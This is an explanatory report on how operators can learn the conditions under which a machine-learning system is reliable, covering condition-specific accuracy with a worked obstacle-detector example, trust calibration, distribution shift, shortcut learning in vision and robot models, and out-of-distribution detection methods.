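# How operators can learn the conditions under which a machine-learning system is reliable

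## Reliability that depends on conditions

A machine-learning system is a computer program that learns from examples. Its developers give it many labelled cases, and a training procedure adjusts it until its answers mostly match the labels. Such systems read medical scans, score loan applications and help to steer cars, often under the charge of an operator, who is a controller, driver, analyst or other user who decides whether to use the system, supervise it or override it. This decision is difficult because the system's accuracy usually varies with conditions such as the weather, the light or the kind of patient, and a single accuracy figure does not show that variation.

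Researchers in human factors, the branch of engineering that studies how people work with machines, found this problem in older kinds of automation. In *Trust in automation*, a review whose terms much later work has adopted, Lee and See (2004) noted that weather and poor maintenance can degrade an automated system until relying on it is no longer appropriate. The problem is harder with machine learning because nobody wrote the rules that a trained system follows, so nobody can look them up to see where they will fail. Operators have to learn some other way when the system is reliable, and that knowledge may or may not change what they do.

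### What an average hides

Take a detector that processes camera images of the road ahead and reports, for each scene, whether an obstacle is in the way. The figures here are invented. The detector works in two conditions, a condition being any describable state of the environment or task. Clear daylight makes up 80 per cent of cases, and there the detector is right 99 per cent of the time. Rain at dusk makes up the other 20 per cent, and there it is right 80 per cent of the time. Its average is

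0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.952.

The operator, judging the same scenes unaided, is right 90 per cent of the time in both conditions.

Someone who knows only the average will compare 95.2 with 90 and leave every case to the detector. That is a sound decision on the information available, and it yields 95.2 per cent. An operator who knows the detector's condition-specific reliability, its share of correct answers within each condition, can leave the daylight cases to it and judge the scenes in rain at dusk herself:

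0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.972.

Errors fall from 48 to 28 in every thousand cases, although neither the detector nor the operator has become any better at the task.

| The operator's policy | Daylight | Rain at dusk | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never rely on the detector | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |
| Always rely on it | 99% | 80% | 95.2% |
| Rely on it only in daylight | 99% | 90% | 97.2% |
| Rely on it only in rain at dusk | 90% | 80% | 88.0% |

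In the last row, the operator mixes up the conditions under which the detector is reliable and unreliable, and the team does worse than the operator would without the detector.

The gain has a general form. Let p(c) be the share of cases that fall in condition c, r(c) the system's reliability there and h(c) the operator's own. Knowing the conditions, rather than only the two averages, is worth

Σ p(c) · max[r(c), h(c)] − max[Σ p(c) r(c), Σ p(c) h(c)].

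This quantity is never negative, but it is zero whenever one party is at least as good as the other in every condition. If the operator's own accuracy also dropped to 80 per cent in rain at dusk, relying on the detector only in daylight would give 95.2 per cent, the same as blind reliance. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, discuss a similar case, a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues in which people guessed other people's income level with a model's help. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the people, and although displaying the model's confidence brought their reliance closer to the model's accuracy, their final answers did not become significantly more accurate.

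A rise in average accuracy can also mislead operators, because an update may introduce errors in cases where they have learned to trust the system. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who has worked for a year with a program that predicts which discharged patients will return to hospital. The program is 95 per cent accurate, and she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The only published number has improved, but what the doctor learned about these patients is now wrong.

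### The error boundary and the performance function

The mapping from conditions to reliability is the system's performance function. For the detector it has two entries, 99 per cent and 80 per cent. A companion paper, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues' *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), defines something finer. Let x be a single input, such as one camera image, and h(x) the system's answer to it. The error boundary is a function

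f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

that takes the value T where the answer is correct and F where it is wrong. It differs from the system's decision boundary, which divides the inputs that receive one answer from those that receive another: for the detector, the scenes it labels "obstacle" from the scenes it labels "clear". Someone who knew the decision boundary could predict every report the detector makes without knowing which reports are false.

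Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that in a task with two possible answers, anyone who knows the system's answer and whether it is wrong also knows the right answer. An operator who knew the detector's whole error boundary could therefore reverse every false report and score 100 per cent. But nobody can expect to know the whole boundary, because she would already have to be able to do the task perfectly.

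What a person can have is coarser. Bansal and colleagues write the operator's mental model of the boundary as m : x′ → {T, F}, where x′ stands for the features the person has available, which need not be the ones the system uses. The step from x to x′ is where probability comes in. Suppose the detector processes a thousand images taken in rain at dusk. On each image it is simply right or wrong, 800 times the one and 200 times the other. If rain and dusk are all that the operator has to go on, the thousand cases look alike to her, and the most she can know is that four in five reports are correct. The performance function is in this sense the error boundary averaged over all the inputs in a condition:

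R(c) = P(h(x) is correct | x belongs to c).

To decide whether to rely on the system in a given case, an operator has to compare the probability that it is right with her chance of doing better on her own. A yes-or-no boundary between reliable and unreliable conditions would settle each case without that comparison.

*Beyond Accuracy* allows for this blur by attaching two numbers to any verbal description of a system's failures: the probability of error where the description holds and the probability where it does not. For a clean boundary, these are 1 and 0. For the detector and the description "rain at dusk", they are 0.20 and 0.01. Bansal and colleagues trace the blur to three sources: the model may get some difficult cases wrong because it was kept simple, the person may be unable to see the features that separate successes from failures, and the outcome itself may involve chance. Descriptions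 also vary in length, and "young patients with low blood pressure" is easier to remember than "older patients with high blood pressure or younger patients with low". In their experiments, people did better with boundaries that were short to state and free of chance.

How finely to divide the conditions is therefore a trade-off between the team's accuracy and how much the operator has to remember and look out for. Suppose that half of the scenes in rain at dusk contain oncoming headlights, and that the detector is right in 65 per cent of those and 95 per cent of the rest. Its overall accuracy in rain at dusk is still 80 per cent, but an operator who knows about the headlights can leave the scenes without them to the detector. This raises the team's accuracy from 97.2 to 97.7 per cent. In exchange, she has three conditions to remember and has to look out for headlights.

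### From belief to trust, and from trust to reliance

An operator's mental model is whatever she believes about a system. The part that matters most here is her own version of the performance function. She may believe that the detector is good in daylight without relying on it. In Lee and See's account, beliefs form an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude, which they define as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system do its job.

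Operators can trust automation without using it. Lee and See mention some who trust it and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, and others who find that switching it on takes more effort than it is worth. Workload and confidence in their own skill also affect whether operators intend to use it. *Trust Us*, a later paper, models this decision as weighing trust against perceived risk. A driver may trust the detector but still watch the road herself outside a school, where she perceives more risk.

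Operators can rely on automation too much or too little. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation malfunctioned and the crew failed to step in. Some paper-mill operators, by contrast, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Human factors researchers call relying too much misuse and relying too little disuse. Lee and See connect misuse with overtrust, where trust exceeds what the system can do, and disuse with distrust, where trust falls short of what it can do. Trust calibration is the match between trust and capability.

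Resolution is a separate property that describes how well trust distinguishes conditions where the system is reliable from those where it is not. It is poor when large changes in capability produce only small changes in trust. The detector shows why an operator may have one property without the other. Trust here means, crudely, the percentage of reports that a person expects to be correct.

- An operator who expects 95 per cent in both conditions is almost exactly right on average and has no resolution at all. She relies on the detector everywhere, and the team scores 95.2 per cent.
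- One who expects 79 per cent in daylight and 60 in rain at dusk has the difference between the conditions exactly right, but her trust is 20 points too low in each. Both figures lie below her own 90, so she never uses the detector and scores 90 per cent.
- A third expects 95 and 85. Neither number is correct and the gap between them is too small, yet each lies on the proper side of 90. She relies on the detector only in daylight, and the team reaches the full 97.2 per cent.

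Operators can therefore make good decisions without perfectly calibrated trust, provided they don't misjudge whether they would do better alone.

Dorsch and Moll define trust calibration by behaviour rather than attitude, as the degree to which people follow a system's recommendation when it is accurate and depart from it when it is not. Behaviour is easier to observe, but this definition doesn't separate trust from reliance. A driver who rightly distrusts the detector in the rain but has no time to intervene would count as badly calibrated. This report therefore uses "trust" for the attitude and "reliance" for the act.

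### When a system works and how it works

Lee and See distinguish several kinds of information on which people base their trust in automation, including performance (what the automation does and how reliably) and process (how it operates). *Beyond Accuracy* similarly distinguishes mental models of when a system errs from mental models of how it works.

An operator can learn when a system is reliable without knowing how it works. A controller who records the weather and the outcome of each of a detector's reports for a few months will have a usable estimate of how reliable it is in different weather. Operators can also get this kind of knowledge from other people. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) found in three experiments that people worked better with a system after reading how it performed on particular subgroups of cases.

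Knowing how a system works is not enough to know when it fails. Chen and colleagues argue formally that an error is a mismatch between the system's answer and the true answer, so it depends on the task as well as the system. Most explanations of a model's output derive from its decision boundary alone. They can help a person understand what the model will answer, but they can't help her understand its errors unless she also knows something about the task. An operator might learn that the detector responds to dark shapes with sharp edges, but to predict its failures she also has to know that wet glass and low light blur the edges of real obstacles. This argument is theoretical. Experiments in the same work showed that people's intuitions affect how far they agree with a model, but Chen and colleagues say these results do not directly confirm the theorems.

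An older view ties the two kinds of knowledge more closely. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) recount definitions of trust in automation that begin with an accurate mental model, which lets the operator understand and predict the system, and they take this to imply that trust depends on understanding. Lee and See likewise accept that people can estimate performance from what they understand of the underlying process. This ability matters most in conditions the operator has not experienced. The controller's notes are no help on the first foggy morning, but a colleague who knows that the detector depends on sharp edges has reason to be cautious. An operator can therefore build a performance function for familiar conditions without understanding how the system works, but that understanding can extend the function to untried conditions.

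Many users feel that they know neither how an assistant decides nor what types of error it makes. *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022) surveyed people who had used an assistant to spot stalled blood vessels in videos. When asked whether they knew each of these things, 72 per cent disagreed or were unsure both times. These answers measure how well people thought they understood the assistant, not how well they could predict its errors. But people did no better on a more specific question. Sixty-two per cent believed that the assistant erred equally often on stalled and flowing vessels, and the answer did not depend on which of three differently tuned versions they had used.

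### What an operator needs

To get from 95.2 to 97.2 per cent, the operator of the detector needs three things.

The operator has to know that rain at dusk should be treated as a separate condition, and that the detector performs worse than she does in it. A rough estimate of the detector's performance is enough if it correctly shows whether it is better or worse than hers.

She has to recognise the present condition in time, which is difficult because dusk and rain can both set in gradually. If she notices only half of the cases of rain at dusk, the team scores 96.2 per cent and half the gain is lost. Too much caution also lowers the score, because daylight is four times as common. If she catches every case of rain at dusk but also takes over in 28 per cent of the daylight cases, mistaking passing clouds for trouble, the score is back at about 95.2 per cent. Lee and See use the term temporal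 specificity for how closely trust follows a system's capability from moment to moment, including the changes that come with a change of situation. When it is low, the operator is still acting on earlier conditions.

The operator also has to be able to act on what she knows. She needs time to intervene, controls that let her do so, and enough attention left over from her other work. If the detector's report reaches the brakes before she can judge the scene, the detector decides every case, including those in rain at dusk, and the result is 95.2 per cent however well she knows its weaknesses.

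## How a trained system represents its surroundings

An operator may see rain at dusk, but the detector receives only numbers from a camera. It can fail in a scene that looks ordinary to a person because of how training shaped its processing of those numbers.

### From image to decision

The camera delivers each image as an array of pixel values. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, that is 150,528 numbers. Rain and dusk change many of these numbers, but none of them measures the weather or the time of day.

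A neural network, the kind of program behind most current vision systems, passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last layer before the output produces a much shorter list, whose entries researchers call features. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines one image classifier with 1,024 features. An image's features are its coordinates in feature space, which has one axis for each feature. Training usually brings images with the same label close together in this space, even when their pixels differ widely.

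To reach a decision, the network computes a score for each possible answer and converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The conversion is known as softmax:

P(answer c | x) = exp(w_c · f(x) + b_c) / Σ_k exp(w_k · f(x) + b_k).

Here x is the image, f(x) is its point in feature space, and w_c and b_c are the weights that training has set for answer c. If "obstacle" gets 0.9 and "clear" gets 0.1, the detector reports an obstacle.

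### Training for a low average error

The developers choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network is on a single example. The training procedure then looks for weights θ that make the average loss small over all N training examples:

minimise (1/N) Σ ℓ(h_θ(x_i), y_i),

where h_θ(x_i) is the network's answer to example i and y_i is the correct one. Every example counts equally, so a condition affects the result in proportion to how often it occurs in the training data. Suppose that one training image in a thousand shows rain at dusk. A detector that gets every one of these wrong loses only 0.1 percentage points of average accuracy. The training distribution is thin there, and a low average error gives no assurance about what the detector will do.

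Bayram and Ahmed (2023), in *A Domain-Region Based Evaluation of ML Performance Robustness to Covariate Shift*, trained several standard classifiers on 20,000 artificial data points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. They then tested the classifiers on points from a distribution that they had moved or stretched. In one test they moved the centre by three standard deviations along one axis, so half of the test points fell in a region where only about 27 of the training points would be expected. The classifiers were strongly biased towards the regions where training points were dense.

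The loss in performance depended on the task. With two input dimensions, the most robust method lost 0.1 to 2.08 per cent of its performance. With four, the loss exceeded 25 per cent in most cases, and the complexity of the underlying rule mattered most. A classifier can therefore do well where it has seen little data if the rule it learned elsewhere happens to hold there, but its average error does not show whether the rule holds.

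### When the data change

Distribution shift is a difference between a system's training distribution and the data it receives in use. *Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (Piratla, 2023) sorts such shifts by what changes. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer to any given input stays the same. For example, the detector may receive more images of rain, but a fallen branch is still an obstacle. In a label shift, the frequency of each answer changes, as when a storm leaves more branches on the road. In a concept shift, the right answer to a given input changes, as when the manufacturer decides that plastic bags no longer count as obstacles. Bayram and Ahmed describe covariate shift as one of the most common cases in practice.

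Some covariate shifts change only how often familiar conditions occur. If a wet season increases the share of cases with rain at dusk from 20 to 50 per cent, the detector's average falls from 95.2 to 89.5 per cent, although its reliability within each condition has not changed. An operator who relies on it only in daylight can continue to do so. The first snowfall is harder to handle because her performance function has no entry for snow.

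A system can fail even when the right answers have not changed. Piratla explains that only some features of the input may have a stable relation to the answer. Others accompany the answer in the training data by accident, and a network that depends on them will fail where the accident no longer holds. He reproduces a 2016 result by Qiu and Yuille in which a detector's score for finding a sofa ranged from 0.1 to the maximum of 1 as the viewing angle changed. In another study he cites, speech recognisers got 4 per cent of words wrong for American accents and between 11 and 55 per cent for Indian ones. Often the system gives no sign of such failures, since a wrong answer has the same form as a right one.

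### Shortcuts

Researchers call a model's dependence on accidental cues shortcut learning. Piratla retells a well-known anecdote about a team that trained a model to tell photographs of tanks in a forest from photographs of empty forest. The model did well on the test photographs but no better than chance in the field. The tank pictures all came from a cloudy day and the others from clear days, so the model had learned to separate dark images from bright ones.

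For some years the best-known example concerned texture. In 2018 Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks, then the standard for images, tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute that these networks favour texture. They point out that the texture in these images covered the background as well as the object, and that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

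In their own experiment, they removed one kind of cue at a time from the images and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet50, an older network, kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away the texture. It kept only 28 per cent when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. People kept 76 per cent on the shuffled images, ResNet50 with a modern training recipe kept 62 per cent, and a newer network kept 65 per cent. Models for medical images depended more on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images depended more on texture. Someone who had learned that image networks in general depend on texture would therefore have been wrong about many of them.

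### An agent that had memorised a game

Brittleness is easier to see in a game, where experimenters can change one thing at a time. Amidar is an arcade game in which the player moves along the lines of a grid, scores for each segment covered for the first time, and has to avoid enemies. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent, a program that chooses actions, trained to play Amidar by trial and error. The agent regularly finished all or most of the first level, and it sometimes moved towards an enemy and turned away at the last moment.

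The team tried to explain such moves by working out what the agent would have done in slightly different situations. When their software produced no sensible explanations, they suspected that the agent was at fault. They ran the game with fewer enemies or none, with some segments already painted, and with the player in a different place. Each time the score fell sharply. Druce and colleagues concluded that the agent had memorised good actions for the situations it usually met, and compared it to an actor who leaves the room because the script says so and has no idea what to do in any other scene.

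In an earlier paper from the same collaboration, *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) filled in a single segment before play began. This left the agent with slightly less to do, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. In the worst conditions it mostly stood still. Agents trained from the outset with filled segments or with new starting positions reached 77 and 90 per cent of the normal score, so the altered games were still playable. The agent's estimate of the reward it would collect was always too high in unfamiliar states, so it gave no warning of these failures.

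More varied training helped. The agent's reward in the altered games almost doubled when Witty and colleagues began each training game with 50 random moves. Druce and colleagues used CoinRun, a game that generates many different levels. They found that after training on 10,000 levels, an agent of the Amidar type succeeded in 80 per cent of new ones, and an agent with a different learning method succeeded in 90 per cent. These algorithms are old, so their scores don't indicate what agents can do today.

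### Shortcuts in current robot models

Robot models from 2025 and 2026 show similar weaknesses. Many are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output the movements of a robot arm. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a shortcut into the training data of a real robot. They demonstrated one instruction only from camera position A and another only from camera position B. When they gave the second instruction from position A, the arm carried out the first. With the pairings swapped, the robot succeeded in 20 per cent of trials. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, raised the success rate to 75 per cent.

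Their analysis explains why the third object helped. Let u stand for what matters to the task, such as the instruction, and v for what does not, such as the camera position. A shortcut is available when the two are statistically linked in the training data:

p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v).

When two equally large sets of demonstrations share no values of u or v, the strength of the link on a scale from 0 to 1 is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety of u and v within the two sets, in bits. If each set has one instruction and one camera position, C is 0 and the strength is 1. If each has two equally common instructions and two equally common positions, C is 4 and the strength is 0.5. Filming the same object from both positions weakens the link further because the sets then overlap.

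More varied training data does not help if the variation is tied to the task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints in a simulation from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoints, success on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) notes that more data reduces the problem only when it adds the relevant variation.

Broader tests are needed to show how common such weaknesses are. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) took a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks and changed one condition at a time, such as the lighting, background or camera position. One of the ten models they tested, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1 per cent of the unchanged tasks. Later papers ran newer models on the same test: ABot-M0 in *RoboSeed* (2026), ΔWAM in *ΔWAM* (2026), and w²VLA in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural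 in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026).

| Success rate | New lighting | New background | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 85.8% | 92.4% | 59.7% |
| ABot-M0 | 94.9% | 94.1% | 65.7% |
| ΔWAM | 86.8% | 94.1% | 60.9% |
| w²VLA | 87.0% | 87.5% | 9.8% |

All four models perform fairly well under new lighting and backgrounds and much worse when the camera is moved, but they differ in other conditions. When the robot arm starts from a new pose, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds in 37.2 per cent of cases, ABot-M0 in 60.8 and ΔWAM in 96.2. When the objects are in a new arrangement, ΔWAM drops to 58.4 per cent, below OpenVLA-OFT's 77.1. An operator therefore cannot assume that one model has the same weak points as another. The models differ in both training and design, and the table does not show which is responsible for the differences in their results.

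Fei and colleagues also examined why some changes did little harm. Many models use a second camera on the robot's wrist. Some of these still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of cases with the main camera's image blacked out, which helps explain their tolerance of new lighting. Rewording the instructions had little effect on OpenVLA-OFT, but in one group of tasks, deleting them had little effect either. When the team changed the request from alphabet soup to tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Moving the target object also caused large drops in success, which suggests that the models had memorised positions.

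*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a training method aimed at these faults. The method had an average success rate of 69.1 per cent on the same benchmark, 11.4 percentage points higher than the best alternative tested.

### A function, not a description of the environment

An ordinary image classifier stores the weights of a function from images to answers. This function returns an answer for any array of numbers of the right size, including a photograph of a kitchen or pure noise. The classifier has no statistical picture of its environment that would let it detect when it has left that environment, although people sometimes say that trained networks contain one.

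The softmax numbers don't solve the problem, although they look like probabilities. With two possible answers, they depend only on the difference s between the two scores, and the larger number is 1/(1 + e^−s). A difference of 2 gives 0.88 and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. The difference is proportional to the distance between the image's point in feature space and the decision boundary. So if an ordinary image gets a confidence of 88 per cent, a strange image twice as far from the boundary gets 98 per cent, even if no training image lies near it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, give this as a reason to look for unfamiliar inputs in feature space instead.

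The training images form clusters in that space, but the network does not store the clusters' locations or how far they spread. Developers usually recover this information by running the training images through the trained network and fitting a second model to the resulting points.

### Distance to the training data

The method Lee and colleagues proposed works with a classifier that someone else has already trained. Its basic form has five steps.

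1. Run every training image through the network and record its features f(x).
2. For each class c, average the features of its images to get a centre μ_c.
3. Measure how the features vary and vary together around these centres, and pool the result over all classes in a single table, the covariance matrix Σ.
4. For a new image, compute the squared distance to each centre, d_c = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c), and keep the smallest.
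5. Flag the image as unfamiliar if this distance exceeds a threshold, which testers often set so that 95 per cent of ordinary images pass.

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image lies from the centre relative to how much each feature normally varies. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. An image 3 units from the centre along the first feature has a squared distance of 9, while an image 3 units away along the second has a squared distance of only 1, because deviations of that size are common there.

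Lee and colleagues tested the method on a network trained to recognise ten kinds of object, using photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar input. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of ordinary images, softmax confidence detected 32 per cent of the house numbers and the basic distance detected 55 per cent. Two refinements, one of which combined distances from several layers, raised the distance method's detection rate to 96 per cent.

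Results vary a good deal between networks. Müller and Hein compared two strong classifiers on a harder set of unfamiliar images. The method accepted 58.2 per cent of the images as familiar with one classifier and 31.3 per cent with the other, although the first was the better classifier. The method assumes that each class forms a bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same spread, but the first network's features did not fit this assumption. Images with small feature values tended to pass as familiar whatever they showed, and plain black images, which a covered lens could produce, often did so. Rescaling every list of features to the same length improved results consistently across 44 networks, and *MahaVar* (2026) refines the distance further.

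*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that these methods test whether an image has unusual features rather than whether it comes from an unfamiliar source, a problem that better measurement cannot fix. If the network never learned a feature that separates fog from a clear grey sky, it can represent a foggy scene much like a clear one, and the method will not flag it. Witty and colleagues found that their Amidar agent did worst in states far from its training data in feature space, where distance can reveal the problem. They noted that another network might fail by confusing states that differ in important ways, and distance would not reveal that failure.

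Familiarity with a condition does not make the detector reliable in it. The detector may have trained on thousands of scenes in rain at dusk and still be right in only 80 per cent of them. Estimating its reliability requires a record of its errors as well as its inputs.

### Clusters and topic mixtures

A second approach sorts the training images into groups and measures the error rate in each. The simplest version assigns each image to the group with the nearest centre. This works badly for mixed scenes, such as light rain at dusk, because each image can belong to only one group.

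Topic models describe each item as a mixture of topics. Statisticians developed them for text, where a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together and a document can be, say, 70 per cent about weather and 30 per cent about traffic. To use one on images, developers first convert each image into discrete features, which take the place of words. The model then finds sets of features that often occur together and describes each image by its proportions of these topics. A second model learns to predict the system's error from these proportions, so the software can estimate the error on a new image by computing its proportions. A hierarchical Dirichlet process is a topic model that infers the number of topics from the data.

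*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) describes a system of this kind that the defence company BAE Systems built for the Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. The underlying network estimated the distance from a simulated self-driving car to obstacles, and the car had to manoeuvre if an obstacle was within 8 metres. The team generated 80,000 images in a simulator, in conditions including rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them.

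Planer and Sierchio then used hierarchical Dirichlet processes to learn the conditions that governed the network's performance. They gave the learning procedure measurements of that performance as well as the images, which they say produced a much more useful set of conditions. They also gave it what they call strategies, which are groups of similar activation patterns inside the network. If the network processes a dark image with a strategy it normally uses for sunny ones, it is probably handling the image wrongly. Separate models predicted the strategy and the performance from the learned conditions.

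Planer and Sierchio report three scores. Coverage, the ability to identify the conditions that affect performance, was above 95 per cent. Correctness, the share of trials in which the system correctly predicted the network's strategy, was 90 per cent when it had to name a single strategy and 100 per cent when it could give a distribution over several. Fidelity, how well the predictions of performance matched actual performance, was 80 per cent when the system used a high-level summary with only a few combinations of conditions and 99 per cent when it used the full learned set.

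These are the developers' own figures, and they come from simulation. The team also measured the network's competency on its training dataset, where networks usually make fewer errors than on new images. The fidelity score is based on the Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1. Lower Brier scores are better, but the paper does not explain how the team converted them into percentages, so the 19-point gap is hard to translate into wrong predictions on the road. The gap still suggests that a short summary of the conditions loses information in the full set, and an operator would have to work with something much closer to the summary.

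## Why the system's conditions do not match human categories

In the BAE Systems project, a short summary of the conditions predicted a network's performance with 80 per cent fidelity, compared with 99 per cent for the full learned set. A description in ordinary words has a further problem, because people did not develop those words to describe a network's errors.

1. People sort environments by what they mean, what causes them and what people use them for.
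2. A trained system's errors follow measurable properties of its input.
3. Those properties vary within the human categories and cut across them.
4. A warning in ordinary words will therefore often be too broad, too narrow or both.

Suppose the obstacle detector performs poorly in rain at dusk because wet roads reflect lamps. The warning "unreliable in rain at dusk" is too broad, because it also covers roads that stay dull when wet. It is also too narrow, because a street-cleaning lorry can wet the road and cause the same reflections on a dry evening.

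### How people sort scenes

The best evidence on how people sort scenes comes from *Visual scenes are categorized by function* (2016). In 5 million trials, observers decided whether two images showed the same category of scene. The researchers also recorded which everyday actions suited each scene, using a list from a US survey of how people spend their time. Observers tended to group scenes that allowed similar actions. Distance in function correlated with distance in category at 0.50, about two-thirds of the highest correlation the data allowed. The correlation was 0.39 for visual features from a neural network and 0.33 for the objects in the scenes.

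*Category systems for real-world scenes* notes that this comparison used 311 fine-grained categories and that simple image statistics may be more useful for broad ones. People may therefore separate broad kinds of scene by appearance, even if they use function for finer distinctions.

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) cites research suggesting that people learn video games by sorting objects into classes and inferring how they affect one another. Weather words also refer to causes. For example, "rain" names what is falling from the sky, regardless of what the camera receives. None of this research had people predict when a machine would fail, so it supports the first premise only indirectly.

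### What the errors follow

Brightness is one measurable property that affects errors. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) darkened photographs by multiplying their pixel values by smaller and smaller factors, then ran a detector that looks for people. The detector performed worse as the images got darker, for people of every skin tone. At every level of darkness, it performed best on people with the fairest skin and worst on people with the darkest. The conditions under which the detector is reliable therefore depend on skin tone as well as brightness.

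Researchers can examine several properties at once by looking at individual objects. *Event-based object detection under adverse lighting and motion* (2026) notes that a detector's average score mixes objects of different size, speed and brightness. To separate these factors, the study measures all three for tens of thousands of objects and fits an equation of the form

log[P(found) / P(missed)] = b₀ + b₁ · speed + b₂ · brightness + b₃ · size.

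The equation has terms for the three measures but none for weather categories. Each measure enters as a logarithm on a common scale, so its coefficient gives the effect of a typical change in that property while the others stay fixed.

Simple measurements do not always work, however. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (2026) examined a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The model scored street photographs on twelve dimensions, such as greenery, and its scores for the same spot differed between visits. The researchers computed six statistics for each image, covering haze, contrast, colour, exposure, sharpness and glare. These distinguished kinds of weather well; fog, for example, moved the haze measure by 2.4 standard deviations. But they explained at most 7.5 per cent of the variance in the score differences. About half of that variance arose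 in the scoring itself, so they could have explained about 50 per cent. On ten of the twelve dimensions, they predicted the differences less accurately than guessing the average would have.

These are changes in scores rather than counted errors, but they weaken the simplest form of the second premise. Unless a system adds randomness, some property of the input must determine when it is wrong. That property may be a complicated pattern in feature space that has no name and that a light meter would not measure. Neither ordinary words nor simple measurements would then describe the failures well.

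### Variation within a category and across categories

*Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) measured how much a vehicle detector's behavior differed between driving conditions. Two samples of the same weather condition differed by up to 0.44 on the paper's scale. Overcast, snowy and rainy days were barely distinguishable from clear days, differing from them by 0.41 to 0.50. Night conditions differed from clear days by 1.77 to 2.36. City and highway driving by day differed by 1.14, more than twice the difference between rainy and clear days.

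A driver warned about rain would have been watching for the wrong condition for this detector, at least by day, but ordinary words do sometimes fit, since a warning about night would have described a large change. The distance also measures a change in behaviour, which is not necessarily a change in reliability. Adjusting the detector's threshold to each kind of weather raised its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, by no more than 0.014 overall.

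One weather label can cover both successes and failures. In the example images of *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a detector still found large, distinctive vehicles in fog. At night, it found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses around it. Because these are a few selected images, they don't show how often results vary within one kind of weather.

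### The variance that categories leave out

Statisticians have an exact way to divide such variation. Let z stand for the measured properties of a case, r for the system's reliability in cases with those properties, and c for the human category to which the case belongs. The law of total variance states that

Var(r) = Var(E[r | c]) + E[Var(r | c)],

where E[r | c] is the average reliability within a category. The first term measures how far the category averages lie from one another. The second measures how much reliability varies inside a category, averaged over all categories.

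An operator whose mental model has one number for each category can at best have the correct average for each. Even then, the average squared error of her expectations equals the second term. No model stated in those categories can reduce this error, so more practice with them will not reduce it either.

For the detector, the 80 per cent reliability in rain at dusk now divides into two equal groups of cases.

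| Condition | Share of cases | Detector's reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 99% |
| Rain at dusk, road does not reflect lamps | 10% | 98% |
| Rain at dusk, road reflects lamps | 10% | 62% |

The overall average is still 95.2 per cent. In squared percentage points, the two terms are

between categories: 0.80 × (99 − 95.2)² + 0.20 × (80 − 95.2)² = 57.8;

within categories: 0.80 × 0² + 0.20 × 18² = 64.8.

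The difference between daylight and rain at dusk accounts for 47 per cent of the variance in reliability, and the other 53 per cent comes from variation within rain at dusk.

An operator who knows only the two categories judges every scene in rain at dusk herself and gets 90 per cent right. If she learns to recognise roads that reflect lamps, she can leave the others to the detector. Her team's accuracy within rain at dusk becomes

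0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 90 = 94 per cent,

and its accuracy over all cases rises from 97.2 to 98.0 per cent. Errors fall from 28 to 20 in every thousand cases.

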